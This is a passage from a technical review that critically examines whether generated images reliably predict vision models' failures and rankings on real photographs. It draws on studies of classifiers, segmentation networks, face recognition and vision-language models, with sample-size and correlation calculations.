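Wiles and colleagues also give the classifier's failure rates on ImageNet's test photographs: 16% for Persian cats, 8% for flies and 18% for crayfish. On Imagen's plain images, the rates were 0.11%, 0.48% and 0.93%, lower by factors of about 145, 17 and 19. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen's images are more canonical and conservative than the photographs people take.

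Those factors are only meaningful if the same rule defined a failure in both sources, which is unclear. The method is meant to ignore harmless confusions by checking the classifier's top three answers and disregarding labels closely related to the true one in WordNet. Other descriptions of the same figures mention only the top three answers, or simply a wrong prediction. The team states no rule for the ImageNet photographs. The three ImageNet rates average 14%, which is also how often this version of ResNet-50 leaves the true label out of its top three across all of ImageNet. This is weak evidence that failures on photographs were counted by the top three answers alone, because the average covers only three classes. If the rule was stricter for photographs, calling a crayfish a lobster would count as a failure on a photograph but not on a generated image.

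The photograph rates are also imprecise. ImageNet's standard test set has 50 photographs per class, so 8% is only four photographs of flies, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 19%. Even 2% is more than four times the rate on Imagen's flies. If the rules were the same, the generated images were easier, though how much easier is uncertain.

Here too, generated images and real photographs each need their own baseline. Comparing the 4.11% failure rate on generated images of flies on flowers with the 8% rate on ordinary photographs of flies would suggest that flowers reduce failures.

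### Thirty-six more confusions

An appendix to the same study reports a larger and more informative check. The search had found 36 more pairs of a true label and a wrong label, each with a context that made the confusion more common on Imagen's images. The team automatically downloaded the first 100 Google images for each prompt, with and without the context, and ran five ResNet-50 networks on them. For 30 of the 36 pairs, no network made the predicted mistake on any photograph, with or without the context. The remaining six appear below, with the percentage of images given the wrong label.

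| True label and context → wrong label | Generated, plain | Generated, in context | Photographs, plain | Photographs, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying → hummingbird | 0.0032 | 7.35 | 1.10 | 10.31 |
| Orange and white chameleon, holding a stick → agama | 0.15 | 1.01 | 1.70 | 4.35 |
| Scorpion on a hand → crayfish | 0.0042 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Lighthouse on a small, distant island → submarine | 0.041 | 12.5 | 0.38 | 2.68 |
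| Jeep parked in snow → snowplow | 0.30 | 17.86 | 5.84 | 21.89 |
| Lighter with a flame → candle | 5.37 | 41.67 | 0.65 | 2.63 |

The error rate rises on photographs in all six rows. The rises for the robins and the jeeps are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values of about 0.01 and 0.002 on Fisher's test if each rate is treated as a count out of 100 photographs. The other four rises are one to three extra errors per hundred photographs.

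Failure rates on generated images and photographs are reasonably close for the same two contexts, but the lighter fails about sixteen times as often on generated images. In every context, the failure rate is a smaller multiple of the baseline on photographs. Robins in flight are mistaken for hummingbirds 2,264 times as often as plain robins on generated images, but only about nine times as often on photographs, because plain robins in real photographs are already sometimes mistaken for hummingbirds. The contexts also rank differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.26 across the six. The lighter is the worst context on generated images and the second mildest on photographs.

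In four of the six rows, the error rate is higher on photographs than on generated images. This doesn't show that generated tests usually understate failures, because a pair entered the table only if at least one network made the mistake on a photograph, which excluded the worst overestimates. Wiles and colleagues presume that the other 30 pairs produced no errors on photographs because there were too few photographs. That may explain "banana → toucan", which happened on 0.047% of generated images in its context, but it cannot explain all 30. Eight of them had error rates above 5% on generated images, and at those rates, the chance of finding no errors in 100 photographs is less than 0.3%. White, fluffy feather boas were classified as Maltese dogs on 42% of generated images, and white envelopes with a red dot were classified as ping-pong balls on 75%.

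Either these failures are much rarer on photographs, or the downloaded images did not show what the prompts described. The second explanation is plausible for the envelope with a red dot, which is an unusual thing to search for on Google. White feather boas are easy to find, so I lean towards the first explanation for those.

### Contexts that a search misses

Imagen's crayfish were blue in nine of the 100 images the team inspected, but by one estimate only one crayfish in 10,000 is blue. A search that starts from plain prompts therefore examines blue crayfish about 900 times as often as they occur in nature. In this case the effect on the error rate is small, since the classifier failed on only 0.93% of all the generated crayfish and can't have missed more than about a tenth of the blue ones. But the search will still find failures on blue crayfish that matter little in ordinary use.

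The automatic search can also miss failures, which is harder to notice. It found that a green background raises the failure rate on Persian cats to 0.64%. When the researchers themselves thought to generate Persian cats walking in snow, the rate was 8.15%. The search had missed this context, presumably because Imagen seldom puts a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it. Wiles and colleagues therefore warn that the method can show that failures exist but cannot prove their absence.

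Naming the contexts in advance solves part of this. PromptAttack, the search method of Metzen and colleagues, builds each prompt by taking one value from each of several lists, such as colours and backgrounds. They compared a generic prompt with prompts that named the kind of car, using 100 kinds and identifying what each image showed with CLIP. Among 40,000 images generated with the prompt "An image of a car.", the rarest kind made up less than 0.01%. When the prompts named each kind equally often, every kind made up at least 0.5%, and about 89% of the images showed the kind requested.

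However, each added list multiplies the number of combinations. PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing, which selects a subset of the combinations so that, for example, every possible trio of values appears at least once. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, found this little better than choosing at random. They generated images of dogs for all 1,032 valid combinations of weather, place, time, colour and viewpoint, so that they knew which combinations were worst, and compared ways of finding them. Covering every trio took 61 combinations, and the classifier was highly accurate on most of them. A method that used the results so far to predict the next bad combination found the worst 103 after about 300 tries.

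An efficient search makes a check against real photographs more important, but Le Coz and colleagues do not describe one. An optimiser searches for the contexts with the lowest measured accuracy, whatever the cause. If the generator cannot draw a context properly, the optimiser will find that context quickly and report it as a weakness of the classifier. Their program filters the images with CLIP, which should help, but the generator also added sunglasses to dogs at the beach and umbrellas to dogs in the rain, so some of the measured effect of "beach" may be due to sunglasses. Nobody is likely to find photographs of one listed combination, a blue dog seen from behind on a foggy night in the mountains, where accuracy was 66%.

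### Orange minivans in a snowy forest

For their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues listed values for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 kinds of minivan. They tested 1,230 of them with 16 generated images each. Among the worst were the small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, which VGG16 often took for snowplows. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, classified the minivans consistently when only one property changed, but when all of them changed, it called 300 out of 1,000 images snowplows. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are often orange, often stand in front of snowy forests, and look less distinctive from behind, where the plow is hidden. A benchmark that changes one property at a time, like the one with 23 contexts, would miss this kind of failure.

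They then retrieved photographs from LAION with CLIP, removed unsuitable ones by hand, and tested the classifiers on the 16 that best matched the description. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals calculated from their counts.

| Classifier | Called a snowplow, 400 generated images | Interval | Called a snowplow, 16 photographs | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 25% | 21–30% | 8 (50%) | 25–75% |
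| ConvNeXt-B | 1% | 0.3–2.5% | 6 (38%) | 15–65% |

For VGG16, this is good evidence that the predicted failure also exists on real photographs. Metzen and colleagues report no baseline on ordinary photographs of minivans, so the drop is unmeasured, but it's hard to believe that a usable classifier labels half of all minivans as snowplows. An afternoon's test on sixteen photographs of white minivans on dry roads would have settled the point.

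The failure rates on generated images and photographs differ in size. For ConvNeXt-B, the lower end of the interval for photographs is six times the upper end for generated images. A developer who relied on the generated images would have cleared ConvNeXt-B for orange minivans in snow, and it would then have failed on more than a third of these photographs. Its low failure rate on the generated images helped to confirm that they showed minivans, but was a poor guide to how it handles real photographs.

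The photographs do not settle whether the classifiers rank in the same order as on generated images. On generated images, VGG16 makes 25 errors for each one that ConvNeXt-B makes. On the 16 photographs, VGG16 and ResNet50 each made eight errors and ConvNeXt-B made six. Because VGG16 and ConvNeXt-B saw the same photographs, only those that exactly one of them got wrong help to separate the two. Even if ConvNeXt-B's six errors were all among VGG16's eight, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.5, and any other overlap would give a higher one. The photographs are compatible with the newer network being much better than the older ones, no different, or modestly worse.

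### Generated images as search queries

A failure search can also use generated images only to find real ones. Testers have done this with vision-language models that report objects that are not there. For an object such as a bathtub, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that are often associated with bathtubs but do not contain one. A diffusion model draws each scene. Over 25 steps, the program then adjusts the diffusion model's inputs to raise the vision-language model's confidence that a bathtub is present while keeping a separate object detector's confidence low. In one case, an image of a shelf of scented lotions gradually turned into one of a person shopping for bath bombs.

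The program then searches a cleaned version of LAION for images similar to the resulting picture. It keeps an image if the vision-language model reports the object and the detector gives the object less than 10% confidence, then searches for more images like those it kept. Colourful bath bombs did make the model PaliGemma report a bathtub on real web images. With 380 kinds of object and three models (PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT), the program found about 950,000 such images, in more than 19,000 groups.

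The detector sometimes misses an object, so some of these apparent hallucinations are correct answers. In a manual check of ten random images per object for PaliGemma, 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, which leaves 87% as genuine errors. Most of the faulty images came from a few objects, such as "car", where the detector did not count vans and trucks.

This is about the strongest available evidence for existence, because it demonstrates many failures on real images. But the 87% figure is the purity of the collection, not the chance that a failure on a generated image will also occur on a similar photograph. The number of failures found does not give that chance either. The program discards the retrieved images that the model got right, so this is hard-image mining applied to real pictures and, like ImageNet-D, it cannot yield an error rate.

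The failures also seem rare in ordinary collections. For several of them, the mistake did not occur on the most similar images in COCO and Objects365, two standard photograph datasets with about 80,000 and 1.7 million training images. Without the generated query, a tester would probably never have looked at bath bombs.

### From real failures back to generated images

All of these searches measure the share of synthetic failures that also occur on photographs. Someone deciding whether to approve a model for use needs to know instead the share of real failures that a synthetic test would have caught. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) come closest to measuring this in *PRIME*.

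The search begins with photographs. A tagging model lists what each one shows, such as "grass", "snow" or "branch", and the program looks for sets of tags on which the classifier does much worse than on the class as a whole. It keeps a set only if accuracy recovers when any one of the tags is left out. On Living17, a collection of 88,400 ImageNet photographs in 17 groups of animals, this produced 132 sets on which accuracy was at least 30 percentage points below that of the class, each based on at least 30 photographs. Accuracy on apes was 86.2% overall and 41.9% when the ape was black and hanging from a branch. Accuracy on foxes was 82.0% overall and 47.8% when the fox was in dry grass.

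Before generating any images, Rezaei and colleagues tested the same tag sets on photographs the search had not used. Accuracy on black apes hanging from branches was 41.2%, almost the same as before. About 86% of the 132 failures showed an accuracy drop of at least 25 points on the new photographs. Across datasets and settings, the correlation between the old and new drops ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. It would be unreasonable to expect generated images to predict failures better than this, since even one set of real photographs does not perfectly predict results on another from the same collection once a search has picked out the extreme groups.

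For the reverse check, they chose two failures per class and two "success modes", tag sets where the classifier got every photograph right. ChatGPT turned the tags into captions like "a photo of a black ape on a tree branch". A diffusion model, adapted to the Living17 photographs much as for the dataset interface, generated 50 images for each caption. They report that the classifier did worse on the images for the failures than on those for the success modes, and take this as support for the method.

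The agreement is welcome, but the test was easy to pass. It compares groups with perfect accuracy on photographs to groups at least 30 points below the class average, so the generated images only had to separate very easy groups from very hard ones. They would still have passed if every accuracy drop had been half as large as on photographs, or if the hard groups had come out in the wrong order. The experiment also leaves out butterflies and dogs, on which the classifier made almost no errors. A caption can also change what a tag meant. In a zoo photograph tagged "white", the tag may refer to a wall, but the caption "a photo of a white fox in a zoo" applies it to the fox. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge this, and use the language model only for the generated images.

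A fuller version would generate images for all 132 failures and count how many show a comparable drop. It would require no new photographs, because the drops on real photographs are already known.

### Which photographs a search engine returns

In a forward search, the photographs come from a query, so, like the generated images, they are not a random sample of reality. Suppose a classifier gets 8% of photographs wrong when the object is large and clear and 32% when it is small or half hidden. If the two kinds are equally common in some context, the true error rate is 20%. But if a search engine returns four clear photographs for every unclear one, the measured rate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 32% = 12.8%. A generated set with the correct error rate of 20% would then appear to overstate the failure.

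CLIP retrieval may have a stronger bias of this kind, because it ranks photographs by how well they match a caption. It can also select photographs that are harder to classify than usual. The photographs closest to "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" will be those in which the orange paint and the snow stand out most, and these features suggest a snowplow. ConvNeXt-B's 38% error rate may therefore be higher than its rate on ordinary photographs of orange minivans in snow. CLIP retrieval is a bigger problem when the tested classifier is itself a version of CLIP, because photographs that the classifier would misread may never reach the top of the results.

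Changing the query can change more than the context. Many flies photographed on flowers are hoverflies, which are striped like bees or wasps, while a search for "fly" returns many houseflies. The species of fly may explain the two photographs mistaken for bees better than the flower does. Adding "in net" to a search for crayfish probably brings up piles of caught animals instead of a single one. As with the food on the plates, a real failure can have a different cause from the one named in the query, and search-engine photographs are poorly suited to telling the causes apart.

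People usually check the retrieved photographs by hand, which is necessary, but they should do it before they see the classifier's answers. Someone who knows that the classifier said "snowplow" will look more critically at whether the vehicle is a minivan. Duplicates are another problem, because popular pictures appear on the web many times with small changes. If 16 photographs include three versions of one advertisement, the intervals in the minivan table are too narrow.

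A better procedure would be to write one query for the ordinary setting and one for the context, and take the results from both in order. People who don't know the classifier's answers would then remove misfits and duplicates from both sets by the same rules, and report how many they removed. The search engine's ranking would still bias the selection of photographs, but it would also affect the baseline, so some of the bias would cancel in the accuracy drop.

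### How many photographs a check needs

To compare an error rate p₁ in the ordinary setting with a rate p₂ in the context, a common approximation for the number of photographs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 8% and 20%, which would be a serious failure by most standards, the formula gives

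n = 7.84 × (0.0736 + 0.16) / 0.0144 ≈ 127

With 30 photographs in each group, as in the first Google test, the chance of detecting that difference is only about one in four. If the context raises the error rate from 8% to 14%, each group needs about 420 photographs. Rare confusions require even more. If flies were mistaken for bees as rarely in photographs as in Imagen's images, a check would need about 1,100 photographs of flies on flowers and 1,100 of plain flies. For the jeeps in snow, about 70 per group would be enough, which explains why 100 were sufficient.

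The number of photographs needed to rank two models on the same set depends on how often the models disagree. If VGG16 is wrong and ConvNeXt-B right on 20% of photographs of orange minivans in snow, and the reverse is true on 7.5%, their error rates differ by 12.5 points, as in the LAION sample. Showing reliably that VGG16 is worse would then take about 135 photographs.

Few rare contexts have that many photographs, but a tester can still check the search as a whole. The tester could collect 20 photographs from each of 40 flagged contexts and match each set with 20 ordinary photographs of the same class, for 800 in each group. That is enough to measure how much worse the classifier does in the flagged contexts on average, but not to identify which of the 40 are false alarms. Adding 40 contexts in which the classifier did well on generated images would also help, because a check confined to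 flagged contexts would miss errors like ConvNeXt-B's on the minivans.

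## Comparisons across many models

Researchers can test any number of models on the same photographs. With a few hundred photographs of a condition, they can score dozens of models, score the same models on generated images of that condition, and correlate the two sets of scores. This mainly tests whether the models rank in the same order on both sets of images. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation, r. Some studies add Spearman's correlation, which applies the same formula to the models' ranks.

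### High correlations that help nobody choose

The scores of these six invented models are in per cent.

| Model | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 18 |
| B | 35 | 14 |
| C | 40 | 16 |
| D | 60 | 48 |
| E | 65 | 44 |
| F | 70 | 40 |

The correlation is 0.91, but the generated scores are 20 points too low on average and rank the three good models in reverse order. Choosing the model with the best generated score would mean choosing D, which scores ten points lower than F on photographs. The correlation is high because D, E and F outscore A, B and C on both generated images and photographs, but the difference between those two groups was already obvious without a test.

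A wide spread of quality inflates the correlation in general. Suppose the generated score equals the photograph score minus a constant, plus a random error with standard deviation τ. If the photograph scores have standard deviation σ, the expected correlation is about

r = σ / √(σ² + τ²)

With an error of 5 points, r is 0.89 when the spread is 10 points but 0.51 when the spread is 3, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

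In other fields, too, correlations can depend on which models are compared. *GraphUniverse* (2025), which compares networks that learn from graphs, leaves its simple baseline models out of one comparison because they "artificially inflate correlation". *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which uses a video generator to predict how often robots succeed, has the opposite problem. Its predictions correlated strongly with real success when the background changed, but when the robots had to handle new objects, all the robots did badly and were hard to tell apart.

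In practice, generated tests can also give inaccurate absolute scores. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports scores for eight robot controllers tested in both a video model and a conventional simulator, which served as the reference. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91, but the video model underrated the three best controllers by 12 to 18 points.

### Streets in fog, snow and darkness

The most thorough comparison of this kind with diffusion images comes from Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. Semantic segmentation means assigning a class, such as "road", "car" or "rider", to every pixel of an image. For each class, the intersection over union is

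IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of pixels of the class that the network labels correctly, FP the number of other pixels it gives that label, and FN the number of pixels of the class that it misses. If a bus covers 1,000 pixels and the network finds 800 of them but also labels 200 pixels of a truck as bus, the IoU for buses is 800/1,200, or 67%. The mean over all classes, mIoU, is the standard score. Riders count as much in it as road surface does, although they cover far fewer pixels.

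The team collected 40 segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries. For real photographs of harder conditions, they used ACDC, which shows streets at night and in fog, rain and snow, and the Indian Driving Dataset (IDD).

The test images came from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an added ControlNet. A ControlNet is a trainable copy of part of the diffusion network that takes an extra input, here a mask giving the class of every pixel, while the original network stays frozen. It was trained only on Cityscapes photographs, with their masks and automatic captions, so it learned to generate streets that fit a mask. The ability to depict fog or night could come only from Stable Diffusion's original training. The combined model was then given masks from the Cityscapes validation set,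 with "in fog", "in night" or "in india" added to the captions. Because each new image should follow its mask, the mask also supplies the correct labels without manual annotation.

The table gives the correlation, across networks, between mIoU on generated images and mIoU on real photographs of the same condition.

| Source of the test images | Night | Rain | Snow | Fog | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
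| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| SDXL, a larger version | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| TSIT, an older image translator | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | not tested | not tested |
| Physics-based fog simulator | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.82 | not tested |

TSIT was trained on real photographs of the bad conditions, and an expert had to design the fog simulator. Stable Diffusion did about as well without that training or expert design.

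SDXL improved the results greatly for fog and India but hardly at all for night and snow. The larger generator may not be the only reason for the improvement, because its images also had twice the resolution, which matters for thin objects such as poles, and its ControlNet was trained on more examples.

### What ordinary photographs already predict

A tester without photographs of fog can still rank the networks by their scores on ordinary Cityscapes photographs. Generated images are worth making only if they predict the ranking on real fog photographs better than those scores do. Loiseau and colleagues rightly make this comparison.

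For fog, models' results on ordinary photographs correlated with their results on real fog photographs at 0.78. Images from the default generator did no better, at 0.77, but SDXL images reached 0.89, a clear improvement. For India, the default generator and ordinary photographs also gave similar correlations. The generated images did much better than ordinary photographs for snow, and for night their correlation was more than double that of ordinary photographs, which must therefore be below 0.43.

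If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.85 means that the generated images put about 82% of model pairs in the right order. A correlation of 0.43 would mean about 64%, and random guessing would average 50%. So at night the generated images are useful for choosing a network, but they still misorder nearly one pair in five, mostly pairs with similar scores.

If the 40 networks were independent, the 95% interval around the night result of 0.85 would run from about 0.73 to 0.92. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the networks are related. Twenty-three use versions of one backbone, ResNet, and eight are versions of SegFormer, a transformer.

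As on ImageNet-D, much of the agreement may come from differences between model families, since newer transformers generally handle bad weather better than older ResNets. Loiseau and colleagues compared the best network of each architecture at night and found that scores on the generated images rose fairly steadily with scores on real ones, while Cityscapes scores did not. They don't report a correlation within any family, which a developer choosing between two SegFormers would want.

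### Levels, classes and sample size

Loiseau and colleagues claim only that generated images indicate models' relative robustness. The lines through their plots fit well, but that does not establish the models' absolute robustness.

Scores on generated images could overestimate or underestimate performance on photographs. The generated scenes reuse Cityscapes street layouts, which should suit networks trained on Cityscapes, whereas ACDC shows different streets. But a network loses points for a correct answer wherever the generated image departs from the mask. A tester with photograph scores for some networks could use the fitted line to convert the generated scores of the rest, but can't fit a line for a condition without photographs. The team also generated flooded streets and burning buildings, on which SegFormer's results looked better than those of weaker networks, but those images aren't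 enough to estimate its mIoU in a real flood.

Agreement is usually weaker for single classes than for all classes together. Of the 93 correlations that Loiseau and colleagues give for single classes in single conditions, only five are higher than the overall correlation for that condition. The correlations range from 0.61 to 0.78 for cars, but from 0.16 in India to 0.55 at night for riders. For bicycles in India the correlation is −0.16, which the team links to how rarely bicycles appear in that condition. The generated images are therefore much less useful for testing how models handle cyclists than the overall correlations suggest.

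About 500 generated images, the size of the Cityscapes validation set, were enough for a stable correlation. That number would not apply directly to image classifiers, because a classifier gives one answer per image, while a network labeling a street scene labels many objects. Using 5,000 images would have made the estimate of the correlation more precise but would not have brought it closer to 1.

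In their appendix on limitations, Loiseau and colleagues note that they tested only segmentation, mostly of driving scenes, and only the Stable Diffusion family. They also discuss the assumption that a mask remains correct when the weather changes. If snow covers the kerb, the right label for those pixels is debatable. ACDC's annotators used photographs of the same places in clear weather to see what lay behind the snow, and they marked ambiguous pixels. The generated set has no such marks.

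The masks can also be wrong because the generator moved something. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which this method changed the layout of the street. CLIP also scored only 71% of the method's night images as closer to the night caption than to the original caption. Yin and colleagues instead edit the photograph itself and carry over features of the original, which raises that figure to 96.5%. Their pipeline uses CLIP to discard unsuitable images, which probably explains part of the increase.

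Their second filter is more worrying when the images are used for testing. The program runs a segmentation network, trained on real photographs, on every edited image and drops the label of any pixel where the network's loss is more than twice, or less than half, its usual loss for the class. This removes badly drawn regions, but it could also remove genuine failures, which also produce unusually high losses and which hard-image mining would keep.

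### Objects that do not belong on the road

Loiseau and colleagues ran a second comparison, on objects that the networks had not been trained to label. They used Stable Diffusion to paint one of 42 kinds of object, including bathtubs, zebras and armchairs, into a rectangular area of a Cityscapes photograph, and used another program to outline the object. Segmentation networks have no label for unknown objects, so the team measured whether each network was less certain about the object's pixels than about the rest of the scene. They compared the results with those on RoadAnomaly21, a collection of real photographs of unexpected objects on roads.

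The pipeline produced 23,040 images, from which people picked 656 that looked realistic, rejecting those with clashing colours or partial objects, such as an animal's head without a body. For several measures of detection, the correlations with real photographs were around 0.8 with the curated set and somewhat lower with the full set, so careful selection helped more than having 35 times as many images. The curators judged only the pictures, not the networks' answers, so they avoided the selection bias of ImageNet-D. For the networks' raw uncertainty about the objects, the correlation was 0.94 with both sets.

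The networks might have been reacting to traces of the painting process rather than to the unknown objects themselves. To test this, the team painted ordinary cars into the scenes by the same method. The networks responded to these cars much as they did to real ones, and quite differently from how they responded to the unknown objects, which makes the result considerably more convincing.

*The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition that reused the 656 images. Across the submissions, scores on these images and on real photographs of unexpected objects correlated at 0.69. Only the score for the painted objects also counted how well a network segmented the rest of the street, which may explain why the correlation was lower than 0.8.

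### Filters in place of generators

Long before text-to-image models existed, researchers tested robustness with simple filters that add blur, noise or artificial fog to a photograph. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) applied 15 such filters, at the middle of five strengths, to Cityscapes photographs. They tested segmentation networks ranging from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023) and compared the networks' scores on the filtered photographs with their scores on ACDC.

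| Filter | Real photographs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The worst score across the filters correlated with the ACDC results slightly better than the average did. Agnihotri and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that filters are a reliable proxy and researchers need not photograph such conditions. A correlation of 0.759 would leave nearly a quarter of pairs of networks in the wrong order, and for fog and night the corresponding filter is barely better than guessing. The night result is unsurprising, since the standard brightness filter makes pictures lighter. The paper also gives no correlation for unfiltered Cityscapes photographs, so the filters' contribution is unclear. The snow filter's correlation of 0.867 may partly reflect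 better networks doing better on almost everything.

Loiseau and colleagues tried a similar fog filter on their own 40 networks and got a correlation of 0.70, twice the 0.349 above. Much of the difference presumably comes from the choice of networks, which is a good reason not to compare correlations between studies as if they depended only on the images. Within their study, the filter's unrealistic fog gave a lower correlation than ordinary photographs with no fog added (0.78) and a much lower one than SDXL images (0.89).

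### Is the prediction about the condition?

Models' results on frost images predict their results in real fog better than their results on fog-filter images do. If an image set made for one condition predicts results in another equally well, it is measuring general robustness, and its predictive success is little evidence that it depicts its own condition correctly.

The BRAVO results address this directly, because Vu and colleagues correlated the scores on each test set with those on every other. The scores combine accuracy with measures of how reliable a network's confidence estimates are.

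| Artificial test set | Real fog | Real night | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on the lens | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Lens flare | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Random textures on road and pavement | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The artificial raindrops predicted fog and snow better than they predicted rain. Lens flare and nonsense textures on the road both predicted rain at 0.94. None of these images came from a text-to-image model, but images from one could also predict conditions they don't depict. Loiseau and colleagues do not report how well their generated snow predicts real rain, for example, which would be a simple check to add.

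Another of their experiments suggests that some of the benefit does not depend on generating images of the condition being tested. They used generated images to adjust each network's confidence scores to better match its accuracy. The adjustment helped all 40 networks on real rain, whether the generated images showed rain or a mixture of cities, seasons and weather that left out rain.

Night is the condition where generated images seem most likely to predict something beyond a model's general robustness. In the BRAVO data, models' results on real fog, rain and snow correlate with one another at 0.92 to 0.97, but with their results at night at only 0.72 to 0.80. General robustness therefore predicts night results less well, and night is also where Stable Diffusion's images improved most over ordinary photographs as predictors.

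### Drones and faces

In 2026, Zhi and colleagues made two comparisons, with opposite results. For the first, an image generator, Nano Banana Pro, added debris to real drone pictures of roads, and people checked the edited pictures and drew the correct bounding boxes by hand. The second tested four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians on drone scenes generated by a different system, with VisDrone, a standard collection of drone photographs, as the reference. Both tasks are scored from 0 to 100, but each uses a different measure.

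| Task | Model | Photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road debris | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74.2 | 66.7 |
| Road debris | Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| Road debris | LocateAnything | 51.8 | 39.5 |
| Road debris | Rex-Omni | 46.7 | 26.2 |
| Traffic | Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| Traffic | RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| Traffic | YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| Traffic | YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

On road debris, the models rank in the same order on generated images as on photographs, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98, but every model scores lower on the generated images. Rex-Omni's score drops the most, because its false alarms rise from about two per image to ten. On traffic, every detector scores higher on the generated images, but the correlation is −0.46, and the best detector on photographs ranks last on the generated images.

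The spread of the models' scores explains part of this contrast. On photographs, the debris models are 27 points apart and the traffic detectors only two. Even on debris, only the differences between Gemini and each of the other models were distinguishable from sampling error. But on generated traffic, Faster R-CNN trails RF-DETR by nearly 13 points, which is too large a gap to call a near tie. The generated scenes showed fires, water rescues and street vendors, while the VisDrone photographs show general traffic. Because of this mismatch, the reversal can't be attributed to the generator alone.

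Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, tested 24 face recognition systems, which decide whether two images show the same person, on 12 synthetic and seven real image sets. For one synthetic set, SynMulti-PIE, the average Pearson correlation with the real sets was 0.85 on a standard error measure, but the average Spearman correlation was −0.10. A few very weak systems that fail on every set could produce that combination. SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k, both built specifically for testing, were among the worst synthetic sets, while MorphFace and Vec2Face, both built for training, were the best.

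Borsukiewicz and colleagues also measured how well the real sets agree with one another, which is the most agreement a synthetic set can reasonably achieve. One of their measures is the share of genuine pairs that a system rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject every impostor. By this measure, the real sets had average rank correlations with one another of 0.58 to 0.78. MorphFace, which comes partly from a diffusion model, reached 0.79, so it ranks the systems about as well as another set of photographs would.

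Its rejection rates still differed from those on real photographs by an average of 24 percentage points. The difference was 12 points for AgeDB-30 and 55 for IJB-B, so rejection rates on these two real sets must differ by at least 43 points, and no synthetic set could match both.

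## Paired real and generated tests of vision-language models

Since 2025, several benchmarks have tested vision-language models with the same kind of question on photographs and generated images. Unlike the search that found the bath bombs, these paired tests keep the images the models got right, so they give error rates for both sources. A difference between those rates can be attributed to the source only to the extent that the images match in content.

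### One hundred cultural facts, three images each

The closest match is in *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of everyday culture in 16 countries and regions. For example, a model sees an image of a snack and chooses which of four places is the one where "this snack" is common among preschool children. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 images. To check them, the team prepared three images for each of 100 facts: one from this generator, one from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Image, and one photograph that annotators picked from the web. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

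| Model | Photographs | Gemini 2.0 images | Gemini 2.5 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 83 | 63 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 78 | 55 | 76 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 68 | 47 | 67 |
| Average | 76.3 | 55.0 | 74.7 |

The older generator's images raise the average error rate from 24% to 45%, and each of the three models loses between 20 and 23 points of accuracy. With the newer generator, each loses only one or two points, and Tan and colleagues conclude that its images are a valid proxy for photographs. Testing with only the older generator would have led to the opposite conclusion about error rates. The three models rank in the same order on every set of images, so either generator would have given the correct ranking.

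The average drop of 1.7 points is imprecise. With 100 facts, a two-point drop is only two more wrong answers. If a model is right on only one of the two images for 15 of the facts, the 95% margin of error on its drop is about ±7.6 points. Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On the full benchmark, the same three models score 86%, 81% and 63% on the newer generator's images, each four or five points away from its score on the 100 facts.

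Label errors alone could explain a drop this small. Three annotators checked a separate sample of 500 of the newer images, and a majority rejected 27 (5.4%) for not showing the intended subject. If a model can only guess among four answers on such images, its accuracy on them falls from about 76% to 25%, which lowers the average by 2.8 points. Label errors could fully explain the older generator's drop only if about 42% of its images failed to show the intended subject. Tan and colleagues do not report how many of those images annotators would have rejected.

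### A prompt that contains the answer

The newer images may also match the photographs because their prompts named the country that the tested model has to identify. Each prompt asked for a photo of the answer "in" that country, so the generator could easily have added flags, street signs, clothing or buildings that give the country away.

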